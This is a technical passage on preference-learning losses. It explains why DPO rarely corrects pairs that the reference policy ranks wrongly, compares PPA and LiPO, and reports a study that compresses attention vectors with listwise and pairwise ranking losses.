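A model can score better on benchmarks without having learned its training rankings. Ranking accuracy tests this learning more directly. It is the share of pairs for which the trained policy gives the winner a higher probability than the loser. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that many leading models of the time were 19 to 59 percentage points below the accuracy that perfect training would have reached. DPO rarely corrected pairs that the reference policy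 ranked in the wrong order.

This follows from how the loss is calculated. Suppose the reference policy makes the loser e⁵ (about 150) times as probable as the winner. With β = 0.1, the trained policy makes the winner more probable once the gap in implicit reward exceeds 0.5, at which point the loss on that pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47. If the ratio is e⁵⁰, which is possible for responses hundreds of tokens long, the gap has to exceed 5 and the loss has to fall to 0.007. Long before then, the implicit rewards rank the pair correctly and the gradient is small. Even perfect training doesn't always make the winner more probable in every pair, because the ideal policy still reflects the reference policy's probabilities.

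Zhao and colleagues found that PPA corrected more of these wrongly ordered pairs than DPO or LiPO-λ did, but whether a pair changed order still depended heavily on how far apart the two responses were under the reference policy.

Ranking accuracy, like the reward-model accuracy that Pukdee and colleagues measured, doesn't measure the size of the gaps between responses. Checking the probabilities requires a known target distribution, which preference datasets rarely provide.

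*DimPO* (Lanz, Cui and Parthasarathi, 2026) had such a target in a problem that involved no human preferences. It compresses the vectors a language model uses to decide how much attention to give each earlier token, so the original model's attention weights form an exact distribution to copy. When the vectors in Llama 3.1 8B were cut to half their size, training on the KL divergence came closest to that distribution, with an average divergence of 0.26. The paper's own method, which combines a listwise ranking loss with extra emphasis on the largest weights, had an average divergence of 0.57, and the pairwise preference losses had averages between 2.06 and 2.88.

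Both methods that used the full list held up better than the pairwise losses when the researchers compressed more layers or tested the model on long texts. Giving the pairwise methods a comparable number of comparisons often did not improve them. The listwise ranking method did better on language tasks than the method that copied the attention weights most closely, and its lead grew once the researchers compressed more than half of the layers.
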